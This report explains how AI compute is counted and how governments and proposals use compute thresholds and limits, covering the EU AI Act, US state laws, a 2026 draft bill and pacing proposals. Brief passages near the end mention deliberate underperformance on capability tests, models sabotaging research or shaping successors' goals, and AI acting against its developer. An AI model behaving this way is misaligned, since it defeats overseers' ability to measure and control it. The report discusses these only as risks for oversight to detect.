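# Governing AI compute limits through developer plans and government backstops

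## What a layered regime is and how AI compute is counted

A layered regime is a form of regulation in which the state sets a goal, the regulated parties write their own plans for reaching it, and the state keeps the power to step in where the plans fail. Governments use versions of it for groundwater, air pollution and failing banks. Whether it could also hold the developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to limits on the computing power they use depends partly on how its parts fit together and partly on whether anyone can count computing power well enough to limit it.

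### The five parts of a layered regime

In an invented example, a lake is filling with fertiliser from the farms around it. The legislature, rather than the farmers, sets the public goal or limit, which is that run-off must fall by a third within ten years. Each farming district then has two years to file a compliance plan that says how it will do its share: which fields it will take out of use, what it will measure, and by what date. In the public review, an environmental agency compares the plan with the goal and approves it, returns it for changes or rejects it. Monitoring follows approval, with gauges in the streams and inspectors on the farms. The backstop is the agency's power to write the rules itself for a district that fails, and to send that district the bill.

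The backstop can apply for three reasons, and a different part of the regime detects each one. The deadline reveals that a district has not submitted a plan. Review identifies a plan that would fall short of the goal even if the district followed it fully. Only monitoring can show that a district is not following a good plan, so a law with deadlines and review but no monitoring has no backstop for that failure. Reviewers also need the one-third figure, because without it they could check whether a plan is complete but not whether it is enough.

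Legislators leave the planning to the districts because the districts know their soils and costs and the agency does not. But a district that writes its own plan has a strong incentive to promise as little as possible, so review and the backstop exist to counter that incentive.

Some of these parts already exist in AI law. The European Union's AI Act tasks its AI Office with monitoring companies that offer general-purpose AI models. To back this monitoring, the European Commission may demand information, evaluate a model itself, request measures up to and including recall from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to its guidelines on those companies' duties (European Commission, 2025). It has held these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. However, the Act sets no limit on computing power that the Commission could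 use them to enforce.

Under pure self-regulation, companies make their own plans and the state plays no part. In the United States, for example, the film studios' trade association runs the board that rates films for age, and no statute obliges a studio to submit a film. In September 2026, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California asked AI companies for a similar arrangement. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to negotiate a joint framework for pacing, meaning the deliberate slowing of AI development above a given level of capability, and to let third parties verify it. The statement said the framework was not meant to replace government action. That caveat makes sense because a company that slows down while its rivals carry on loses ground, a situation that Axios'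 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma in its headline. Outside verification would show who had broken the agreement, but it would not by itself make breaking it less attractive.

Direct command specifies the required conduct, as a speed limit does, and the regulated party files no plan for complying. Under licensing, an activity is unlawful until an authority approves it, as driving alone on a public road is before passing the test. In a layered regime, the activity usually continues while the authority reviews the plan, so delay harms the regulated party less and the public more. These categories overlap. A backstop is often a direct command held in reserve, and a law that barred AI companies from starting training until a regulator had approved their plans would amount to licensing.

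### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

"Compute" is short for computing power. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. In the paper's example, an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

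A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers train it on text that they have cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer first runs a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. A backward pass follows, to work out how each parameter should change so that the next prediction is better. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, because the computer has to carry the error back through the layers of the network and also compute a correction for every parameter. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on methods for studying how models scale, uses this accounting: 2 FLOP forward and 4 backward, so 6 per parameter per token. The total is then

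C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Then N is 10^12 and D is 2 × 10^13, and

C ≈ 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

In a worked example, the European Commission calculates that training a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The hypothetical model would take 1,600 times as much compute.

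The distinction between active and stored parameters matters because many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper, says that for these models N should cover only the parameters used for a given token. If the invented model stored 5 trillion parameters and used 1 trillion of them at a time, the answer would still be 1.2 × 10^26. Using the stored total in the formula would overstate the compute fivefold.

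The factor of 6 is a rule of thumb. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions of AI training, finds that it is typically between 5 and 8, depending on the model, which would put the example between 1.0 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The factor varies partly because the formula omits arithmetic that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once; *ScAn-Bench* includes a separate term for it. The formula also fits reinforcement learning less well, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts a forward pass to generate each answer, another through a reference copy of the model, and then the ordinary training step, for a total of about 10 FLOP per parameter per generated token. This stage was once small enough to ignore, but Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek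 used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run.

A second way to calculate the same total is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Erben and colleagues put the top speed of an Nvidia H100 chip close to 10^15 FLOP per second and say training runs achieve 20% to 60% of it. At 40%, training the invented model would take about 35,000 of these chips 100 days. The two methods use different records, so an outsider can compare their results.

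Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute counted for the most capable models includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic training data. Developers need not count safety tests, or exploratory research that only yields lessons for their staff. This count is reasonable for the EU's purpose of sorting models. A government that wanted to limit research compute would need a different count, because the standard one leaves out much of that compute.

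### Why regulators look at compute

A regulator who wants to act before a dangerous model exists has few things to measure. Nobody can test an untrained model's capabilities or count its users. But the developer can estimate its training compute from the planned architecture and amount of data, and has a strong commercial reason to get the estimate right. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know a model's approximate size with enough certainty one to three weeks before the main run starts. They infer this from limited public information about how companies plan.

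Compute is also expensive, which separates large developers from everyone else. At the $1.80 per chip-hour that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the chips for the invented model would cost about $150 million for the final run alone, excluding staff. (Their own figure, $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, implies that each chip does more computation per hour.) Few organisations can spend that much, so a rule that applies only to very large runs spares universities and small firms. This advantage shrinks if the threshold stays fixed. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so a fixed number of FLOP covers more and more developers.

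*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fuller case for governing AI through compute, based on four properties that most later work also relies on. Compute is detectable because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw as much power as a town. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same chip's time at once. It is quantifiable because one can count chips and look up their speeds. Its supply chain is also concentrated, since one manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

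The other ingredients of AI do badly on the same tests. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once it is published. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Talent is hard to measure, and restricting researchers could infringe their civil liberties. The contrast is convincing for hardware itself, but less so for how the hardware is used. Sastry and colleagues concede that an inspector who finds a data centre still does not know whether a training run is taking place there.

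Compute is a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler write that more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, but each of these relationships is loose. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer study, and should generally not use it to decide which safety measures a developer must take.

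### Thresholds and limits

That advice concerns compute thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Unlike a limit, it can lawfully be crossed, just as a shop can lawfully exceed the turnover at which it must register for value-added tax. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, a company whose model reaches it must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on further duties, such as assessing and reducing risks. The company may argue that its model does not belong in the category that carries these duties.

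A compute limit is an amount or share of compute that a developer may not exceed, or must reserve for a stated use. The literature sometimes uses "limit" to mean a threshold. Heim and Koessler, for example, introduce thresholds as "limits", although their proposal sets no maximum size for a training run.

A limit on training compute tolerates less estimation error than a threshold does. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate, in the company's best judgement, to within 30%. If the legal line is 10^26 FLOP and a developer reports 0.9 × 10^26, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^26. If the line is a threshold, the worst outcome is that the developer takes on its duties late. If it is a limit, the developer could have broken the law without knowing it. To be safe, it would have to stop at an estimate of about 0.77 × 10^26, giving up nearly a quarter of the allowance.

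The weakness of compute as a measure of danger is also a bigger problem for limits than for thresholds. If a harmless model crosses a threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, whereas a limit would stop the developer from building it. The case for thresholds therefore doesn't justify limits without further argument, even though both use the same count of FLOP.

Limits came under active discussion in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. The letter does not call for a slowdown now or specify a compute limit (reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open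 Letter*). IFP, a US policy institute, finds the word "pacing" vague and has suggested one concrete reading, which is to set thresholds for the riskiest automated AI research and give companies that exceed them incentives to move compute to other uses.

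## Compute thresholds as a test of who is covered

The frontier AI laws passed so far use one of two compute thresholds to decide which developers have duties. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The United States first set one at 10^26 FLOP in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since written the 10^26 threshold into state law and added a test of the developer's revenue.

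### What the two values trigger

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

The American order was mainly a way of collecting information. A company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the government, describe how it protected the model's weights (the trained values of its parameters) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The threshold was lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A separate reporting duty covered large computing clusters. Heim and Koessler point out that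 it applied to whoever possessed the hardware, whether they used it to train models or only to run them.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that developers write and publish, which includes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In California, every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP has some duties, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish such a framework. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

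The revenue test exempts small companies that train a large model. At the chip prices and speeds used to estimate a $150 million cost for the hypothetical trillion-parameter model, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $125 million and a run of 10^25 about $12.5 million. A start-up can raise either sum from investors long before it has customers or a compliance department. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, the AI company Anthropic asked for exemptions to avoid burdening start-ups, and gave as examples a cutoff of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

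Revenue can also arrive too late to serve as a test. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train one of the largest models in the world and still have less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to governments, addresses this by counting spending as well as revenue. It would cover a developer that trains models above 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

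| Law or proposal | Training compute | Size of company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | No test | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological sequence models) | No test | Revoked |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | State law |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion | Proposal |

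### The argument for compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds argue that a regulator that cannot examine every model should begin with those trained with the most compute. They reason that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, that more capable models can do more harm, and that a developer can calculate the compute before training the model.

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, the regular relationships measured between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 essay in an AI policy newsletter, acknowledges that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. But it notes that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, and that models of similar ability, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1,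 had used similar amounts. If the link holds, the threshold is also hard to dodge, because training with less compute to stay under it usually produces a weaker model.

However, developers can also make a model stronger after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, while fine-tuning has usually taken only about 1% of the main run's compute. At those rates, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 1 to 4 × 10^26, even though its training compute would be only about a fifth of the American threshold.

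Inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer questions, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so its owner can improve its answers by using more computation at that stage. Training compute does not include this computation, and Transformer accepts that a threshold may increasingly miss dangerous models as a result.

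Distillation is harder still to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on text written by a large "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 10^27 FLOP to train, has 1 trillion active parameters and writes 2 trillion tokens for the student to learn from. Writing takes one forward pass per token:

2 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training a student with 50 billion parameters on that text takes

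6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The total is 4.6 × 10^24, less than half of 10^25, even including the compute the teacher used to generate text. The student will probably be weaker than its teacher, but it gains some of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. It stays below both thresholds unless the law counts some share of the teacher's 10^27 toward its total. People can also distil models they don't own, and in its framework Anthropic asks for channels through which developers can report outsiders who do this without permission.

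The step from capability to risk has drawn a different kind of criticism. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds built on it may soon become obsolete. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had a similar doubt that year when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill. He asked whether the law should instead look at a system's "actual risks" regardless of its cost and computation. (A year later he signed SB 53, with its line at 10^26.)

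These critics are right that how dangerous a capability is depends on circumstances. Heim and Koessler list the number of people who want to misuse AI, their means, and how well institutions can cope with an attack. A count of FLOP doesn't measure any of these. They still see two reasons to expect risk to rise with capability. Many abilities, such as finding flaws in software, help attackers as well as defenders, and people rely more heavily on a more capable model, so its failures matter more. Those reasons apply to general-purpose models but give little indication of the risk from a small specialised model for biology, which is presumably why the American order set a threshold a thousand times lower for such models.

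Compute's clearest advantage is timing. Heim and Koessler grant that capability tests and direct estimates of risk track danger better than compute does, but reject them as a first filter because they are hard to carry out and come late. They worry less than some critics that developers will hide their compute use, since outsiders such as cloud providers can check how much a customer used. Transformer calls it very unlikely that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it.

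There is less agreement on what an early estimate should include. Unlike the EU, Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, leaving out fine-tuning and synthetic data. They argue that scaling laws describe that run and that fine-tuning uses little compute by comparison. They add that other companies often fine-tune a model repeatedly after its release, so counting fine-tuning would require someone to keep measuring. The argument that fine-tuning is small looks weaker now, given how much of R1's compute DeepSeek used after the main run.

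Heim and Koessler's general answer to the critics is that a threshold only selects whom to look at. They would still let a government require some precautionary safeguards at the threshold, provided it lifts them if they prove unnecessary. Transformer also argues for filtering first and testing afterwards. Without the filter, it argues, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose no danger, and start-ups would suffer most.

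This answer works well against the complaint that large models may be harmless, since crossing the threshold places little burden on their developers. It is much weaker against the problem of dangerous models below the threshold, which the regulator never examines. The objections about distillation, inference and more efficient training are therefore more serious than the general complaint that compute is a crude proxy.

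### How a fixed threshold erodes

The effect of better algorithms on a fixed threshold is easy to calculate. If a capability needs C₀ FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / r^t.

A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years (10^26 / 9) if efficiency triples each year, or about 2.8 × 10^24 (10^26 / 36) if it improves sixfold each year. The state laws would stop covering some new models with that capability almost immediately. The EU's threshold would continue to cover them for about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one.

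If the compute needed for a training run falls threefold each year, a run that costs $125 million today would cost about $14 million in two years. If it falls sixfold each year, the run would cost about $3.5 million, which a great many organisations could afford. Both figures assume that the price of computation stays the same, so any fall in that price would reduce them further.

Both rates are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. Doubling the annual rate cuts the estimate of compute needed after two years to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The formula also applies one rate to every capability, but a new method might greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model for mathematics while hardly reducing it for anything else. The calculation can therefore show that a fixed threshold loses its meaning within a few years, but it is too rough for a legislature to use to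 set a threshold for 2028.

It is also not obvious that the threshold should go down. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for large training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. A legislature that wants to cover only the leading developers would have to raise its threshold at that pace, from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 in two years. One that wants to keep covering a particular dangerous capability would have to lower it to 1.1 × 10^25 over the same period, assuming the compute needed for that capability falls threefold a year. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of 144. Unless the law states which aim its threshold serves, nobody has a basis for updating it.

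The leading models already exceed both thresholds. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts them at about 10^27 FLOP, ten times the American threshold and a hundred times the European one. At fourfold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so companies some way behind the leaders may soon exceed the American threshold too.

### Keeping a threshold current

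The simplest remedy is to let someone change the threshold. The AI Act allows the European Commission to amend its threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission's 2025 guidelines still used 10^25. California's law requires a state department to review the definitions each year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. In its framework, Anthropic proposed that a government agency review the criteria at least annually, with safeguards against too much discretion.

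The safeguards matter because whoever can change the threshold can choose which companies it covers. An administration could lower it to cover a company it dislikes, or raise it to exempt one it favors. Test results could constrain these decisions. If models just above the threshold repeatedly prove harmless, that is a good reason to raise it, and finding dangerous abilities in a model just below it is an even stronger reason to lower it. The regulator would therefore need to test some models below the threshold, even though a strict reading of the rule would limit testing to those above it.

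Another approach is to change what counts toward the threshold. A regulator can add reinforcement learning without much difficulty because it is part of training. Transformer suggests including inference compute too, but the total isn't fixed before release because it depends on how many questions people ask and how long they let the model work on each. A rule could count the most computation the developer allows per answer, though the developer could quickly change that setting. Counting distillation would mean tracing where the training text came from, which is hard if the developer gathered the teacher model's answers without permission.

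"Effective compute" adjusts the raw count for better algorithms. In the threefold example, a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP two years from now would count as 10^26 of today's FLOP. Heim and Koessler regard it as a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure, and every calculation would depend on the uncertain rate of algorithmic progress. Versions of SB 1047 avoided this calculation by covering models with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge", and a developer could not be sure whether the law applied until it had trained and tested the model.

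A more thorough change would be to set the threshold by company instead of by model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the single model a poor target for regulation, because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. For example, a company could train five models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and run them together. It would have used 3 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but none of its models would exceed a threshold of 10^25. A threshold on the company's yearly research spending would cover it, and would not become less effective as algorithms improved.

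Such a threshold leaves out small companies, and in two years a small company might be able to train a model that only the leaders can train today. Anthropic's framework covers only developers that meet both tests. A law that covered developers meeting either test would include a small company with a very large model, but it would also bring back the burden on start-ups that the revenue test is meant to remove. I see no wording that avoids both problems.

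### The dispute over the October 2026 draft

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. A day later, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but expected it to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

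The claim that the draft uses 10^25 rests on a description by Sacks, who was attacking the draft. The figure is plausible because Anthropic's framework uses 10^25, and a company spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A more important and less certain question is whether the draft kept the framework's test of company size. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes that test to the framework and not to the bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language but left some things out, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

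If the draft has no size test, Sacks has a strong point. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $12.5 million at the prices used above, and less each year, so many start-ups could reach the threshold. If the draft has a size test, the law would apply only to companies with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, and the framework adjusts the revenue figure for inflation. Few people would call a company that large a start-up, though more companies will reach that size if the industry grows.

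Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November. According to EconoTimes, he argued that the proposed threshold is about a hundred times below the compute used for the leading models and that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than their smaller rivals. Anthropic says it based its criteria on its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. By that reasoning the gap is irrelevant, though it would be decisive if the law were meant to follow the frontier. To answer Anthropic, Sacks would need to show that models between 10^25 and 10^27 are safe enough to ignore. Anthropic's framework gives no calculation showing why the threshold should be 10^25 rather than a nearby number.

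Most critics from the safety side were angry about other parts of the draft. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that they objected to how hard it would be to block a dangerous model, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on overriding state laws. But one of their complaints is relevant to any threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft "remarkably rigid" because only Congress could strengthen its rules once it had displaced the state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found rulemaking power "almost nonexistent" in the draft but very strong in the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill from July 2026.

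In remarks that thezvi reprinted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock also saw a reason for the weakness: a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a strong power. But a weak power could leave a compute threshold out of date. If Congress took four years to revisit the threshold and efficiency tripled each year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP when the law passed would need about 1.2 × 10^24, roughly an eighth of the threshold that Sacks considers too low.

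## Limits on training and research compute

Several proposals from the second half of 2026 go beyond thresholds and would restrict how much compute developers may use or what they may use it for. Depending on the kind of limit, the effect on a large developer's research would range from barely slowing it to stopping it.

### What each kind of limit restricts

Suppose a developer owns 800,000 H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, they perform about 10^28 FLOP in a year. The developer uses 40% of this compute to serve customers and the other 60%, or 6 × 10^27 FLOP, for training and research. The training and research compute costs about $7.5 billion at the chip prices used above. The table applies one example of each kind of limit to this developer.

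| Limit | Example | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on a single training run | 10^26 FLOP | Use all 6 × 10^27, split into at least 60 runs |
| Cap on total research compute | 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year | Train one model of that size, or several smaller ones |
| Minimum shares | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | Use 5 × 10^26 to improve its models, if customers take the full 70% |
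| Progressive tax | 50% of the cost of research compute above 10^27 FLOP a year | Use all 6 × 10^27, for an extra $3.1 billion a year |
| Full pause | No training and no research into better models | Serve customers with existing models |

A cap on a single training run restricts the size of the largest model and little else. The developer in the example could still use all its chips to train many specialised models, or to run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. This kind of cap is the simplest limit to write, because it can be measured in FLOP, as thresholds are.

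A cap on total research compute covers those experiments too, so legislators would have to define research. The definition would have to include abandoned runs, small trials of new methods and synthetic data generation. It would also have to cover the compute that AI systems use to write code for the developer's own researchers, although this is technically inference.

A minimum share sets no number of FLOP. It reserves part of whatever compute the developer uses for a stated purpose, such as serving outside customers. If customers use E FLOP a year and their minimum share is s, the developer's total use T has to satisfy

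T ≤ E / s.

In the example, customers use only 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If customers had to account for at least 70% of the compute used, the developer could use at most 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP, and more than two-fifths of its chips would stand idle until it found more customers. Its compute for improving models would fall to about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. A company with popular products could therefore do more research than an equally large company without them, and a laboratory with no customers could do none. Companies would also have a reason to sell AI services below cost, because each extra FLOP they sold would let them do more research. That would spread AI through the economy faster. A government worried about unemployment would want the opposite, and might prefer to tax the use of the most capable models.

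A progressive tax lets developers decide how much research compute to use, but the rate rises as they use more. Companies would give up their least valuable experiments first, so the industry could reach a given reduction while losing less of value than if every company had to cut by the same share. However, the government could only guess how much compute companies would use at the price it set. A company with rich investors might pay the $3.1 billion and keep using as much compute as before.

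A government could combine these limits by putting a hard cap on each company's total research compute, taxing the compute below it at rising rates, and capping individual runs. The hard cap would suit dangers that may appear suddenly, such as a model that acts against its developer's intentions, because a wrong guess about the quantity of compute could then be very harmful. The tax would suit harms that grow gradually as AI improves and that society needs time to adapt to. The cap on individual runs would guard against evasion, since a company that understates its research can hide a thousand small experiments more easily than one run that uses tens of thousands of chips for months.

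### The AI Futures Project's proposals

*How to pace the US frontier* proposes the most detailed set of limits. The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, wrote it shortly after the employees' open letter of July 2026. The group calls its ideas tentative and says it spent most of a week on them. It assumes that the federal government would enforce the limits, though some might need an act of Congress.

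The limits would start with a temporary pause, because a pause needs almost no preparation. Companies could use their compute only for external inference (running finished models for outside customers) and would have to leave the rest idle. They could not train new frontier models. But they could generate large amounts of training data before the pause and save it for later, and their staff could keep looking for ways to run existing models more efficiently.

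After the pause, companies would use at least 70% of their compute for external inference and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave about 5% for capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. This 5% would have to cover training, experiments and any AI systems that help with them.

The external share has a loophole. A customer could use the company's models to generate and grade training data, then sell the results back to the company, so compute used for research would count as serving customers. AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data from outsiders and from training on customer data or records of external use. Auditors with wide access inside the companies would check that they follow these rules.

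Deciding what counts toward the safety share is harder, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. The group would make companies publish the work rather than have regulators judge each project. A company that used the reserved compute for capabilities research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. In the example above, a quarter of the developer's compute costs about $3.1 billion a year, so the developer would have a strong financial reason not to do this.

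Publication could also make the safety research worse. If companies had to release everything, they would probably keep their newest code and methods out of the experiments, and the results might not apply to their best models. Companies would therefore publish all results but could withhold some code with prior approval, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. They could also ask auditors for further exceptions. The group would start with a share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities. The government would raise the share to 25% only once the arrangement produced useful safety work without too much capabilities progress.

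Even then, the group assumes some leakage, with the safety research improving capabilities as much as another 5% of total compute would. On that assumption, the developer in the example would have the equivalent of 10^27 FLOP a year for capabilities, which is a sixth of what it had before. It would have a twelfth if only the official 5% counted.

The percentages could change with new evidence. The group wants the government to measure the abilities of companies' models, including unreleased ones, and to tighten the percentages if progress is too fast. Companies would then have a reason to make their models do badly on tests. The group expects auditors to catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

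As an alternative to the shares, AI Futures Project suggests an age limit. Companies could use AI in their AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a limit on research tools and puts no ceiling on compute, but it would become stricter as progress sped up. Suppose models gain the equivalent of a twelvefold increase in training compute each year. A nine-month-old model is then behind the newest by a factor of

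12^0.75 ≈ 6.4.

If the annual gain rose to a hundredfold, the factor would be about 32, and nobody would have to revise the rule. The group also notes that people who doubt AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to oppose the age limit, because they expect it to change little.

Another advantage of the age limit is that the public would get new models before companies could use them for AI research, the reverse of what happens when a company keeps its best model in-house. The limit would also delay a highly capable model's chance to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. But auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research. Asking a new model to fix a database, for example, might or might not count, depending on what the database is for.

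The group is confident that strict limits would make sense by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which it defines as the point at which companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would be worthwhile today, but they all want trials now, particularly of a safety share between 5% and 20%, because the publication rules need testing.

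### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, would also start with a pause, but would then move to licensing. The House version generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure each year. The definition includes integer operations because a count of floating-point operations alone would miss any arithmetic a developer did in whole-number formats.

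Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above that threshold, or deploy an unreleased one. Released models could stay in service. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said, as quoted in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Read literally, though, the ban on modification would also stop a company from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous fault.

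During the pause, 10^25 FLOP would be a cap on single runs instead of a threshold. That is about 1% of the compute used for the leading models. On its own, the cap would let the developer in the example use its research compute for more than 600 runs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each. Other parts of the bill might prevent some of these runs, because the bill also bans what Casar calls "AI building AI" and restricts systems that could help create superintelligence.

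The pause has no fixed end. A president who opposed the new department could leave its posts empty, but that would prolong the pause. AI companies would therefore have a strong interest in seeing the department staffed quickly, but much less interest in strict rules. After the pause, developers would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and federal approval before releasing it.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent and would not depend on compute. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from before the bill's introduction, defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A regulator can only confirm such abilities once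 a model exists, and by then the developer has built what the law prohibits. The compute line applies before training begins, which makes the pause much easier to enforce than the ban. People who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction.

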